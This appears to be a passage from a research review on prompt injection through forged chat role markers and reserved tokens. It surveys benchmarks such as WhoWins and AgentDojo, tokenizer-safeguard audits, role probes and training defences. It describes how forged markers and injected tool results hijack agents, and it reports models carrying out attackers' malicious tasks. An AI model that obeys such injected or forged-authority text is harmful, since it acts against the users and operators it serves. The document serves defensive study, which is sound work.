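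| Model | Base version | Instruction-tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | +0.15 | +7.82 |
| Qwen3-8B | −0.46 | +0.68 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | −2.60 | +0.33 |

A difference of x in logits multiplies the odds by exp(x). In the tuned Qwen3-8B, the reserved tokens therefore roughly doubled the odds of the attacker's tool over the user's. In the base version, they cut those odds by more than a third. Tuning increased the effect of the reserved tokens in all three pairs but didn't significantly change the effect of the added length. Three pairs from two families are a small sample, and the size of the change varied widely.

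### Why two other tests found little effect

Deng and colleagues had made a similar comparison on Qwen3-8B earlier in 2026. When they split the role markers into single characters, the probability of the attacker's tool call fell only from 100.00% to 99.99%. They concluded that the attack relied on how the markers looked and that the reserved tokens didn't matter.

Zhan and colleagues obtained nearly the same result when they used that measure on their own cases. The probability fell by 0.14 points on Qwen3-8B and from 95.5% to 55.7% on Llama-3.1. The Qwen3-8B probabilities started above 99% in every selected case, so a real loss of authority could leave them almost unchanged. Their version of the test also required the model to begin a tool call, so the measure couldn't register cases in which the model would have called no tool. When the model wrote its own reply, splitting the markers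 into characters lowered attack success on Qwen3-8B by 54 points.

That figure is much larger than the 8 points for the usual way of splitting, even though the reserved tokens are absent in both cases. The identity gap therefore also depends on how easily the model can recognise the marker in its ordinary form, so it isn't a fixed measure of how much a model trusts reserved tokens.

Yang, Jang and Lim (2026), in *Nameless Tokenization*, also found at first that reserved tokens had a small average effect. They hid an instruction in text that five open models had to classify or answer questions about. The system message described the task but didn't warn about injections. The instruction succeeded 62.4% of the time without role markers, 92.8% with forged markers made of ordinary tokens and 99.9% with reserved tokens. Forged markers therefore added 30.4 percentage points, and reserved tokens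 added another 7.1.

With success already so high, the reserved tokens had little left to add. The researchers then added a warning to the system message that the user's message was data and that the model should ignore any instruction inside it. The results, in percent, varied widely:

| Model | No markers | Markers as ordinary tokens | Markers as reserved tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.0 | 2.4 | 8.1 |
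| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.1 | 50.0 | 98.3 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 0.0 | 23.3 | 99.0 |
| Qwen-3.8-27B | 65.2 | 41.2 | 45.9 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.0 | 100.0 | 98.3 |

For Llama-3.1, the reserved tokens now accounted for about 48 points, close to the 50 to 58 points in the InjecAgent tests. The warning almost completely stopped the plain injection on Llama-3.1 and Ministral-3, but a forged marker got past it nearly every time, plausibly because the warning covered the user's message and the marker made that message appear to have ended. The reserved tokens added nothing on gpt-oss-20b, which followed the injected instruction despite the warning, with or without markers.

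### Gaps in the standard safeguard

Edelman and colleagues assumed that attackers can't produce reserved tokens. Trusting only real markers protects a model only if that assumption holds. If serving software turns an attacker's text into a reserved token, a model that follows this rule will accept the forged marker. A website would have the same problem if an uploaded file could rewrite its own Content-Type header.

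The usual safeguard is a setting in the software library of Hugging Face, a company that hosts many open models. According to the library's *Tokenizer* documentation page, the setting splits special tokens into ordinary ones. It is off by default, and developers have to apply it only to untrusted text because the real markers need to remain reserved tokens.

Even when the setting is on, it covers only tokens that a model's configuration declares as special. Many configurations don't declare the markers for tool calls, tool results and reasoning. Zhan and colleagues checked the 400 most downloaded chat models on Hugging Face that met their criteria. These models shared 67 distinct tokenizer configurations. In 33 of those, used by 255 of the models, the setting left intact at least one such marker that an attacker could produce.

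A separate audit by Yang and colleagues reached a similar result. All 256 chat tokenizers they examined converted forged markers into reserved tokens by default, and with the safeguard on, 56.6% still converted at least one. That share was 85% among Qwen models and zero among those from Meta, Google and OpenAI. The two audits count different things, so their percentages aren't directly comparable.

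The markers that the safeguard misses matter for agents, which read outside text through the tool channel. When Zhan and colleagues forged only such markers, the identity gap was between 9 and 20 points on the four models they tested. When both kinds of attack used reserved tokens, these attacks had success rates 18 to 51 points lower than attacks that forged a system message.

Even a setting that covered every marker would not end the problem. When attackers adapted to the loss of reserved tokens, their success rate in direct-harm tests rose back to within 2 to 12 points of the undefended rate. The tests covered only open models that developers run on their own servers. Commercial services that accept only text may reject or rewrite marker characters before they reach the model, and outside researchers can't see which tokens the model receives.

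### Position, role and text label

A forged role marker helps an attacker most if the model respects the rank of the role it names. Laddha and colleagues tested how much authority a genuine system role adds to an instruction. A system message usually comes before the user message, has a higher-ranked role, and often contains text that identifies it as a policy. If a model ignores the system message, any of these differences could be responsible.

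The WhoWins benchmark has 1,080 scenarios in which no single reply can satisfy all the instructions. The instructions conflict over the format of the same data, which tool to call first, where to write a file, the order of several steps, or whether to carry out a restricted action. They come from the operator, a configuration file, the user, a tool result or a saved note. A program checks which instruction the model followed, so no language model has to judge the replies. The full study scored almost 1.9 million replies.

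To isolate the role, the researchers put an operator's policy in the system message, followed by a conflicting instruction from another source. They then moved the policy to a user message but kept the order and the wording, including the line that identified it as a policy. For gpt-oss, they used the developer message instead of the system message, since that model's format puts an application's instructions there.

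In tasks that involved calling a tool or writing a file, models followed the policy less often when it was in the system message than when the same text was in a user message. The difference appeared in all 26 configurations of the 14 models and ranged from 6 to 49 percentage points. The table gives the range for each model family. Negative numbers mean that models followed the system message less often.

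| Task | Qwen 3 | Qwen 3.5 | gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls and file writing | −49 to −6 | −30 to −9 | −14 to −11 |
| Order of steps and restricted actions | −29 to 0 | −27 to 0 | +19 to +26 |
| Output format | −4 to +3 | −4 to +13 | +11 to +14 |

The top row may partly reflect the way chat templates arrange the input. All three families list the available tools in the system or developer turn, so a policy in that turn is next to the tool descriptions, while a policy in a user message comes after them. The experiment can't separate the effect of this placement from the effect of the role. In formatting tasks, which need no tools, no configuration showed a significant penalty for the system message.

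Rank did affect gpt-oss in the other tasks and when the policy came last. In that position, the two gpt-oss models followed the developer message about 88% of the time, but followed the same text in a user message only 54% to 63% of the time. OpenAI trained these models to follow an instruction hierarchy, which is a likely cause, although gpt-oss also differs from the Qwen models in its chat format. The Qwen 3 models followed the system message 20 to 48 points more often when it was moved to the end, but the system role itself gave little or no advantage there.

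These percentages exclude replies that followed neither instruction. This matters for gpt-oss, which often asked a question instead of acting. When the policy came first in the main set of conflicts, gpt-oss-20b followed it in 63% of the counted replies but only 35% of all usable replies. Most of the instructions were also single lines written for the benchmark, shorter than a typical operator's policy.

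### A boundary without a rank

Zhan and colleagues compared text that had a real marker with text that didn't, and found that reserved tokens raised the success of a forged message by up to 66 points. In WhoWins, both versions had real markers but named different roles, and a system message often had less influence than a user message with the same text. Both results can hold because a marker can signal that a new instruction has begun without conveying how high that instruction ranks.

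Several results support this interpretation. Zhan and colleagues changed the role named in the forged message from system to user while keeping the same reserved tokens. The identity gap changed by no more than 3 points on Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1. On GLM-4.5, the gap was 25 points smaller for the user role, but only because the split version succeeded more often. The versions with reserved tokens succeeded about equally often under either role.

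The researchers also replaced each marker's learned vector, the list of numbers that represents a token at the model's input, with that of a reserved token with a different function. The attack still succeeded 87% of the time on Qwen3-8B and 96% on Llama-3.1, compared with 84% and 98% for the correct vectors. When they used the average vector of the marker's ordinary pieces instead, success on Llama-3.1 fell to 58%. The models seem to have responded more to a general property of reserved tokens than to the specific marker.

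In WhoWins, Laddha and colleagues gave models two conflicting instructions. Models followed the first one 20 to 61 points less often when a real message boundary separated the two than when both were in one message. Both messages had the user role, so the boundary changed the outcome without giving either instruction a higher rank.

Message order may strengthen the effect of a forged marker. In WhoWins, Qwen models followed the later message 60% to 89% of the time when messages from users, tools and saved notes conflicted. An injection in a tool result arrives after the user's request, so a forged boundary could make it look like the newest message.

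A result from Yang and colleagues points the same way but is harder to interpret. In their tests without the warning, forged system messages succeeded 46.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% for forged user messages. If models gave forged text the authority of the role it named, the system version should have done at least as well. But the two attacks also differed in layout. Llama-3.1 followed the forged system messages only 26% of the time in these tests but 98% of the time in the InjecAgent tests, so something other than the role must have contributed.

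The explanation remains an inference from separate experiments. Of the four families in the main InjecAgent tests, only Qwen3 also appears in WhoWins, and Qwen3-8B has the smallest identity gap. None of these studies used role probes to check whether a forged marker changed the inferred role or made the model more likely to act for some other reason. The explanation is least likely to hold for gpt-oss, where the declared rank did affect which instruction the model followed. Yang and colleagues tried forged user and system messages on gpt-oss-20b, but the model already followed 98% of injections without markers, so forging either role could hardly raise the rate.

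## Whether reliance on wording predicts successful injection

Within a single model, injections succeed more often when the model represents the injected text as coming from a more trusted role. It is unproven whether models that rely more on wording are easier to inject, because the published comparisons don't separate reliance on wording from other differences between the models. Edelman and colleagues changed what one model relied on by fine-tuning it, but they tested whether it could name the right speaker, not whether it resisted attacks.

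Comparing attacks on a single model holds its size, training and refusal habits constant. Such a comparison can show that the role the model infers correlates with the attack's success, but not how the model would behave if it relied less on wording. Comparing different models addresses that question, but the models also differ in many other ways. Showing that reliance on wording causes hijacking requires an intervention that changes only that reliance.

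### Attacks on a single model

Ye and colleagues compared attacks only with other attacks when they measured the rising success curves on gpt-oss-20b. Gupta and Tembey also tested harmless text with the same layout. They gave Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B-it each 2,000 documents containing an injected instruction and 1,000 harmless ones. Another language model judged whether each response had followed the injection.

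They scored every prompt with a role probe and four other internal signals. The table gives each signal's AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless prompt. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Method | What it looks for | Qwen, successful attacks | Qwen, failed attacks | Gemma, successful attacks | Gemma, failed attacks |
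|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role probe | Outside text that resembles system text | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| Attention Tracker | Attention moving away from the trusted instruction | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| Exposure probe | Signs that the model has just read an injection | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |
| PIShield | Signs that the prompt contains an injection | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |
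| J-Lens | Active concepts related to attacks | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.519 | 0.788 |

The role probe detected successful attacks better than failed ones, as we would expect if role confusion helps attacks succeed. PIShield and J-Lens detected failed attacks better. Gupta and Tembey suggest that a model can easily recognise a blatant injection and so refuse it, while a subtler one leaves a weaker trace and influences the answer more.

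The successful and failed attacks also differed in wording, length and type, any of which could affect the scores. The researchers had replaced some failed attacks with stronger versions that presented the injected instruction as authoritative. These versions made up 7% of the successful attacks on Qwen and 41% of those on Gemma. Such text might raise both the system score and the success rate without one causing the other. The role probe's advantage was smaller on Gemma, where the stronger versions were common, so those versions probably don't explain the whole pattern. Ruling them out would require matched attacks.

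Edelman and colleagues found a closer match with injection success by asking the model directly. The user quoted part of an earlier message and asked, in effect, "Did I send this?" Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma 4 31B attributed part of a tool message to the wrong source exactly when that part belonged to a successful injection. In a set of 1,000 conversations per condition, both models misattributed every injection and no clean text.

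Role confusion predicts this result, but the attacks could use imitation markers as well as wording, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of wording. Injected text could also easily corrupt the models' answers about who was speaking. When it told them how to answer, Gemma misattributed almost none of the injections and Qwen only 25%, but a role probe still classified part of every injected message as something other than tool output. A model's statement about who is speaking can therefore differ from the role it has inferred, which is a reason for caution about any test that relies on such statements.

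### Asking different models who sent a passage

Edelman and colleagues used an attribution test called "Who Said What" to compare models. They gave each model a conversation and picked a snippet of a few tokens that occurred only once in it. The user then asked whether the message containing that snippet was a tool result. The researchers compared the model's scores for "Yes" and "No" with the correct answer.

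The test for reliance on wording used real agent conversations, with the contents of several consecutive messages merged into one message and no markers in between. The model was asked for the role of a passage in the middle that had originally come from a different role. A model that relies on wording will name the original role instead of the merged message's role, which is the correct answer according to the markers.

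To measure reliance on structure, the researchers filled the messages with random web text, so the wording gave no hint of the sender, and added imitation markers. They tried several marker styles on each model and kept the most effective one.

Gemini 3.6 Flash made mistakes with imitation markers but hardly ever with misleading content. GPT-5.4 made more mistakes with misleading content than with imitation markers alone. The researchers conclude that models rely on different mixtures of the two cues and rarely on the real markers alone.

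In the full results, models that did well on one version tended to do badly on the other. Edelman and colleagues warn that this trade-off is probably weaker than it looks, because the answers changed with the exact wording of the question. The two error rates also aren't directly comparable, because the structure rate comes from the most successful of several attacks on each model, while the content rate comes from a single arrangement. A model with hypothetical error rates of 60% on one version and 40% on the other doesn't necessarily rely more on the cue with the higher error rate.

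### Hijacking the same models as agents

Edelman and colleagues' AgentDojo test used over a hundred random pairs of a user's task and a malicious task for each model. In the control condition, the user asked for the malicious task after the model had completed the first one. In the injection condition, the user asked only for the first task, and a tool result contained the malicious one, with imitation markers and user-like wording.

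The injection rate divided by the control rate estimates how much of a real user's influence the injected text had. The table lists the models from highest ratio to lowest.

| Model | Injection rate divided by control rate | Malicious tasks done when injected | Malicious tasks done when the user asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 103.6% | 29.7% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.3% | 45.2% | 46.9% |
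| GPT-5.4 | 96.2% | 47.8% | 49.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 92.6% | 61.7% | 66.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.9% | 43.2% | 65.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 63.1% | 22.0% | 34.8% |

A ratio near 100% means that the source of the request made almost no difference overall. Opus 5's figure above 100% is within the margin of error, and the researchers doubt that the model obeys injections more than it obeys users. The ratio compares two averages, so it doesn't show that a model carried out the same tasks in both conditions.

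These attackers had more freedom than usual because they could put any text into a tool result and the software passed it on without escaping it. Escaping replaces characters such as line breaks and quotation marks with codes, so that nothing in the text can pass for part of the surrounding format. The attackers still couldn't produce reserved tokens, so a model that accepted only real markers would have resisted the attacks. AgentDojo normally escapes tool results and writes them in YAML, a common format for structured data, so its usual scores aren't comparable with these.

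Edelman and colleagues repeated the test on two models under stricter conditions. With AgentDojo's default YAML, the ratio for GPT-5.4 was still 87%, but the attack failed on Claude Opus 5. They then switched to JSON, another common format, and escaped line breaks and quotation marks in the injected text. In this format, Opus 5 was about as vulnerable as GPT-5.4. The ratio was 84% for Opus 5 (95% confidence interval 76% to 92%) and 83% for GPT-5.4 (75% to 90%).

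The researchers also built a simpler testbed with 24 everyday tasks involving bank accounts, calendars, documents, email and climate control. Any task could serve as the user's request or as the injected one. This removes most of the difference in how acceptable the two requests are, although some tasks, such as paying an invoice to an outside account, look suspicious when they appear in a tool result. Every task ends in a specific tool call, so a program can check whether the model followed the user or the attacker. On clean versions, all the models chose the right call more than 95% of the time.

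The attack succeeded every time against GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5. It succeeded 98.8% of the time against Claude Sonnet 5, 98.5% against Gemini 3.5 Flash and 72.5% against Gemini 3.1 Pro.

### Whether these results can rank models

The agent tests show that these models are easy to hijack, but they provide little evidence about whether reliance on wording is the reason. The attacks used combined spoofing, which should work equally well on models that rely mostly on wording and models that rely mostly on markers.

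The models also rank differently for safety in the two agent tests. Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted the attack best in the simple testbed but had a ratio of 96% on AgentDojo. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest ratio on AgentDojo, but the attack always worked on it in the simple testbed. Gemini 3.6 Flash, which gave the clearest contrast with GPT-5.4 in the attribution test, has no result in either agent test.

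Only five models took both agent tests, which is too few for a convincing ranking. If reliance on content and attack success were unrelated, all 120 possible orders would be equally likely, and the two rankings would match perfectly by chance less than 1% of the time. But they would match with at most two separate neighbouring pairs swapped in 8 of the 120 cases, or about 7%. Three of the five models also come from Anthropic and probably share training methods, so the five are not independent cases.

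A comparison of eight models offers some indirect support. Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, wrote 41 pairs of incompatible instructions, such as answering in JSON or in plain English. They put one instruction in the system message and the other in the user's message, then measured

authority effect = compliance with the system message − compliance with the same instruction when it comes first in a user message that contains both.

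A positive number means the system role adds influence. The number was +0.45 for Gemma-4-31B, +0.20 for gpt-oss-20b and +0.19 for Gemma-4-E4B. It was between −0.15 and −0.29 for Qwen2.5-7B and two Llama models, so moving an instruction into the system message made those models less likely to follow it. The effect was close to zero for Gemma-3-27B, whose chat template has no separate system role, and for the small Gemma-4-E2B.

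When the user's message told the model to disregard earlier instructions, the two Llama models followed the system message no more than 2% of the time. The three models with a positive authority effect showed no comparable drop. This fits the idea that models which give weight to the declared role are less influenced by wording. But the tests covered conflicts between a developer and a user over matters such as format and style, and no user message was disguised as coming from another role.

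Llama-3.1-8B also shows why reliance on markers and respect for rank need separate measures. Its large identity gap in the previous section showed that reserved tokens strongly affected its behaviour, but it followed the system message in only 10% of the conflicts here.

Comparisons between model families can also confound the effects of training and chat format, a problem Laddha and colleagues acknowledge in their own study. When an operator's instruction came first, gpt-oss-120b followed it in 76% of the replies that chose a side, while Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, a model of similar size, did so in 35% to 37%. The two models differ in both training and chat format, so the gap can't be attributed to either one.

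### Changing what one model relies on

Fine-tuning avoids this problem because the copies start from the same model. Edelman and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of Qwen3.5-27B on the attribution question. They trained one on injections with misleading content and no imitation markers, and the other on injections with imitation markers. The training was otherwise the same. They then tested both copies on new tasks and injections, with the question reworded. The table gives the share of correct answers.

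| Test | Original model | Trained against misleading content | Trained against imitation markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean conversations | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Misleading content | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Imitations of Qwen's own markers | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Six other styles of imitation marker | 0% | 36.2% | 100% |

Each copy learned to resist new examples of the cue it was trained on. Training against imitation markers gave no protection against misleading content. Training against misleading content helped with a few styles of imitation marker, but not with Qwen's own style, which an attacker would be most likely to imitate. A model that had learned to accept only real markers would have scored 100% in every row, so neither copy had learned the correct rule.

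This agrees with the toy experiment, in which training against misleading wording left the network vulnerable to imitation markers. It also shows that a model's reliance on wording isn't fixed, since a modest amount of training removed the errors on new injections of the same kind.

The experiment doesn't show that reducing this reliance prevents hijacking, because the reported scores are based on answers to a question about senders. A model could learn to answer that question correctly and still follow a web page's instructions. Even if the training carried over to actions, the first copy would probably remain vulnerable to combined spoofing in Qwen's own format.

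### Misreading a role and obeying anyway

A hijacked model may have correctly attributed a sentence to the web page and acted on it anyway. In that case, removing its reliance on wording to identify roles would not prevent the injection.

Kariyappa and Suh (2026), in *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, examined models' written reasoning to find where failures occurred. They sorted violations into three kinds: the reasoning missed a relevant instruction, it ranked the instructions wrongly, or it reached the right decision but the answer departed from it. When no extra turns separated the conflicting instructions, most of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's violations came from ranking them wrongly. In longer conversations, it increasingly missed the system message's instruction. In safety tasks, most of Claude Sonnet 4.6's violations were answers that departed from the right decision in its reasoning.

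In one of Kariyappa and Suh's examples, the system message forbade revealing an access code, and the user asked for the instructions as pseudocode. The model's reasoning mentioned the ban, but its answer included the access code. A misread role can't easily explain this case, although, as Kariyappa and Suh recognise, written reasoning may leave out part of what happens inside a model.

They also told Gemma-4-31B to answer only in English and later had the user ask for French. The model kept to English 61.7% of the time when one unrelated exchange separated the two instructions, and never when eight did. When the researchers asked it directly whether the instructions conflicted, it was almost always right, but its ability to identify the conflict didn't determine its answer.

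Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, found a similar gap with injections. They trained linear probes to detect whether the latest tool result contained an attack, using the model's activations just before it replied. Across eight models with 2 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, the probes' AUROC was 0.93 to 0.98 on kinds of attack, tasks and agent instructions absent from their training data. The AUROC stayed above 0.99 on Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-31B when the attacker kept rewriting the injection until it worked. Gupta and Tembey report that in a sample of 634 injected turns that the probe flagged on Qwen3-8B, the model explicitly recognised the risk in 47% and still took no defensive action.

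A probe can detect an attack without identifying who sent it. Dong and colleagues found the signal in the base versions of two Qwen models, before any chat training, with AUROCs of 0.96 and 0.95. The signal therefore doesn't depend on what chat training teaches about roles, and much of it may be a response to suspicious wording. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) reports that a standard probe on Qwen3-8B flagged 98% of harmless text that resembled an attack, even in applications it had seen in training. Training on such text reduced this to 6%.

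Dong and colleagues built a defence that starts the model's reasoning with a short warning when the probe detects an injection. It reduced attack success on Qwen3-8B from 47.2% to 2.9%. Giving the same warning at every turn, regardless of the probe, reduced it to 3.6%. The warning evidently works without the probe's signal, which mainly spares ordinary tasks from unnecessary warnings. The defence's success therefore isn't good evidence that models have information about the attack that they fail to use.

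Leong has withdrawn an earlier claim that models recognise forged authority and then obey it. In *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, Leong (2026) had counted responses as recognising a forgery if they contained certain keywords, but the keywords mostly appeared in negated phrases. Two judges who didn't know the experimental condition found recognition in at most 1 of 150 responses from GPT-4.1-mini. In a repeat of the experiment with full records, only 25 of 509 responses that carried out a deletion also expressed doubt about the request.

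Leong's probes identified the source of a passage with at least 97.5% accuracy in four open models. Their accuracy was already nearly perfect at layer 0, before the model had done much processing, and fell to chance when Leong removed the role markers and delimiters. Such a probe may detect only the formatting around the text, so its accuracy doesn't show that the model uses the source to determine its output.

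### Readable roles and effective edits

*Readable Before Actionable*, by Yu, Xing and colleagues, tried to rule out formatting as an explanation. Each prompt contained a command, such as adding two numbers. The user asked the model either to carry out the command or to summarize a note that contained it, and the command appeared with or without quotation marks. The experiment used 1,440 prompts each for Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

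The strictest test paired quotation marks with one role during the probe's training and with the other role during testing. A probe that relied on them would have failed. The probe's AUROC was 0.924 on Qwen and 0.918 on Llama, compared with 0.508 for a classifier given only features such as length, position and punctuation.

"Role" has a narrower meaning here than elsewhere in this literature, because the probe distinguished only instructions to follow from material to process. Every prompt was a user message, and only the wording of the user's request indicated the difference. The result shows that models represent the purpose of a passage, but not that they track the chat role declared by a marker.

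Yu and colleagues then tested whether changing this representation changes what the model does. They took the difference between the average activations for instructions and for data, scaled to length 1, as the role direction d. For a pair of prompts with activations h and h′, they replaced only the part of h that lies along d:

new h = h + [d · (h′ − h)] d.

The expression in square brackets is a single number that measures how far apart the two prompts are along the role direction. In the test, one prompt called for a calculator and the other for a weather tool, and the researchers checked whether the edit made the model choose the other tool.

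| Layer edited | Tool choice changed by editing along the role direction | Tool choice changed by editing everything else |
|---|---|---|
| 8, 12 and 16 | 0% | 0% |
| 18 | 82% | 4% |
| 20 | 96% | 6% |
| 22 | 98% | 7% |

In Qwen, a probe could detect the role at layers where editing it had no effect on the model's choice. *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in Qwen3-4B. A probe could detect an attack in early layers, but edits before layer 19 hardly changed whether the model complied.

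The later layers' response to the edit isn't clear evidence that role controls what the model does. Both prompts in each pair were genuine user requests, so they had the same role and differed in the tool they needed. An edit that turned a calculator request into a weather request must also have carried information about the tool. Yu and colleagues say the test measures sensitivity along the direction and doesn't compare prompts that differ only in role.

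On real attack sequences from AgentDojo, the role direction predicted whether an injection would succeed, but editing along it had little effect on the success rate. Without retraining, the direction separated hijacked runs from resisted ones with an AUROC of 0.835 at layer 24. In one set of Qwen tests, editing along it left the attack success rate near the original 34.6%, while editing along a different direction, taken from the contrast between hijacked and resisted runs, lowered the rate to 21.2%. On Llama, editing along the role direction lowered the rate only from 32.5% to 31.6%, while editing along the outcome-based direction lowered it to 19.5%.

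This weakens the causal interpretation of role-probe scores in general, since a score can predict hijacking even if the model doesn't use what the score measures. It doesn't directly test the user scores that Ye and colleagues measured, because the two kinds of probe were trained on different contrasts.

The same difference between reading and control applies to a probe that Balp-Straffon and colleagues used on Llama-3.1-8B. The probe predicted whether the model would follow the system or the user with 97% balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for the two outcomes), compared with 80% from the type of conflict and the style of the prompts alone. It reads the model's state just before the answer begins, when that state must already differ depending on which one the model will follow. The result therefore shows that the decision can be read from the state, but not that the model identified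 the roles correctly and then disregarded them.

Some edits did change the decision. Balp-Straffon and colleagues averaged four probe directions, each trained on one kind of conflict. Adding this average to the activations raised compliance with the system message from 13% to 53% of coherent answers. The direction that best separated the two outcomes raised it to only 16%. They tested only one model and four conflicts over format and style, and even the best edit had no useful effect in two of the eight test conditions.

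### The comparison that would settle it

The missing experiment would compare copies of one model that differ only in how much they rely on wording. Researchers could vary the share of training examples in which the wording and the real markers disagree, while keeping the tasks, the amount of training and the examples of refusal the same. They would need several copies at each level, because chance differences in training can lead copies to learn different rules.

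The researchers would measure each copy's reliance on content with an attribution test that words the question in several ways, and check the results against role probes. They would then run every copy as an agent and compare how often it follows injected requests with how often it follows the same requests from a real user. If, among copies that followed the real user equally often, those that relied more on content were easier to hijack, and the probes showed that injected text looked less like user text in the resistant copies, role confusion would be the best explanation. If reliance on content fell and hijacking didn't, the models would be either identifying the source and obeying anyway or confusing roles because of some other cue. Edelman and colleagues' two copies of Qwen3.5-27B would be a natural starting point.

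The attacks would also have to adapt to each copy, with the same number of attempts allowed against each. Fixed attacks can make a change look more protective than it is. The monitor that Kariyappa and Suh added to GPT-5.3 reduced violations by 86% under fixed attacks but by only 45% under adaptive ones. In tests by Yu and colleagues, editing Llama along a fixed direction gave no protection against adaptive attacks.

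If a copy of a model ignores wording but treats imitation markers as real, an attacker who can try both wording and markers will switch to markers and succeed about as often as before. Reliance on wording would then predict which attack works on a model, but not how easy the model is to hijack.

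## Ways of making the declared role binding

The nosniff header works because the server sends a label that an uploader can't alter, and code in the browser follows that label whatever the bytes look like. A comparable defence for language models needs a role signal that outside text can't imitate, and a mechanism that ensures the role determines how the model treats the text. Most published defences provide the signal but rely on training to make the model follow it.

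These defences also depend on the serving software assigning the right role. *When Context Gets Root* argues that the software can't avoid ranking its inputs, because without ranks the model couldn't tell a user's instruction from an attacker's. If the software labels a stranger's text as the user's, a defence that enforces roles perfectly will give the stranger the user's authority. The official rankings differ in strictness, and Anthropic describes its ranking for Claude as non-strict.

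| Defence | Where the label enters | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Delimiters and marked data | The prompt | The prompt's own explanation, or training |
| Segment embeddings | The vector for each input token | Training |
| Rotated embeddings | The vector for each data token | Training |
| Role vectors at every layer | Each token's activations, layer by layer | Training |
| Position gaps | The position number of each token | Training |
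| Separate streams | A separate sequence for each role | Training |
| Role probes as detectors | A record on the server | A check that can block the text |
| Isolation outside the model | A record attached to each value | Ordinary program code |

### Labels in the text

Early defences put the label in the prompt. Spotlighting, which Hines and colleagues published in 2024, marks outside text with special delimiters. It requires no retraining, so it works only to the extent that the model already respects the label. StruQ, which Sizhe Chen and colleagues published the same year, adds new delimiter tokens between the instruction and the data. It also fine-tunes the model on examples in which the data contain a stray instruction and the correct answer ignores it.

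Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) ran a comparison in *Instructional Segment Embedding* that helps separate the effect of the tokens from the effect of the training. They fine-tuned Llama-2-13B on a standard set of instruction examples, either clean or with injections added to some of them. Each attack tried to make the model output a particular word. The in-domain attacks resembled the injections used in training, and the out-of-domain attacks placed the injected text differently. The table gives success rates averaged over four kinds of attack, with results for the paper's own method in the last column.

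| Training examples | Attacks | Parts separated by ordinary text | Delimiter tokens | Segment embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | In-domain | 49.2% | 49.4% | 33.7% |
| Clean | Out-of-domain | 52.9% | 49.3% | 38.9% |
| With injections | In-domain | 7.7% | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| With injections | Out-of-domain | 19.5% | 17.1% | 9.7% |

After training on examples without injections, the delimiter tokens made little difference, probably because no example required the model to use them. Training on injections produced most of the reduction in successful attacks, even when only ordinary text separated the parts. Adding delimiter tokens to that training nearly eliminated successful in-domain attacks but lowered the success rate of out-of-domain attacks by less than 3 percentage points.

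Wang and colleagues also found that better delimiters helped little. When they retrained the vectors of the existing marker tokens during fine-tuning, accuracy on their four sets of attacks changed by at most 3 points on Llama and 5 on Gemma. Wu and colleagues point out that a label carried by only a few tokens may lose influence over a long document, and that an attacker who learns the delimiters may be able to forge them. Forgery is a practical risk because of the gaps in the standard tokenizer safeguard.

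### Labels in the input vectors

A model begins by looking up a vector for each token. The vector for "send" is the same in a user's message as in a web page, so the model has to work out from the surrounding tokens which of the two it is reading. Wu and colleagues add a second vector that depends on the role:

input vector = token vector + role vector.

The design has four role vectors, for system text, user text, outside data and the model's output, which the model learns during fine-tuning. Each token's vector is added to the vector for its role. In an invented example with two numbers per vector, suppose a word's token vector is (0.2, 0.7), the user vector is (0.1, 0) and the data vector is (−0.1, 0.3). The word then enters the model as (0.3, 0.7) in a user's message and as (0.1, 1.0) in a web page. Llama-3.1-8B's vectors have 4,096 numbers, so four roles add only 16,384 numbers to the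 model's 8 billion. BERT, an earlier language model, used similar vectors to mark which of two passages a token belonged to.

Every token now carries the label, and outside text can't change it, because the software adds the role vector after tokenization. But the label isn't necessarily binding, because later layers can still give more weight to the wording than to the role vector.

With clean training, the average success rate of in-domain attacks was about 16 points lower than with delimiter tokens. The most effective of the four attacks still succeeded 60% of the time, down from 93%. In a second set of tests on Llama-3-8B, resistance to injections rose by 5 to 25 points, depending on the training data. Wu and colleagues also used 691 harmless prompts to check whether the model had become too ready to refuse. Compliance rose by about 10% after one kind of training and fell slightly after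 the other two. All the conversations had a single turn. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the method gives limited protection against attackers who adapt to it.

In *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, Bolliger and Jäger combined role vectors with delimiter tokens on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They used five levels, running from the platform's rules (level 0) through the developer's prompt, the settings for a particular user and the user's message to tool output (level 4). The model learned from pairs of answers to the same conflict, one following the higher-ranked instruction and one the lower. For each pair, the training required the first answer to beat the second by a margin:

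margin = α × (j − i) × (k − 1 − i),

where i is the level that should win, j is the level that should lose, k is the number of levels and α is a constant. With k = 5 and α = 0.3, the margin is 4.8 when tool output conflicts with the platform's rules but only 0.3 when it conflicts with the user's message. The conflict at the centre of most agent hijackings therefore has the smallest margin of all ten pairs.

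Bolliger and Jäger removed one component at a time and found that the role vectors mainly changed how readily the model refused, with less effect on how accurately it resolved conflicts. A general shift towards caution would also reduce attack success, so it could explain some of the benefit that other studies attribute to role vectors.

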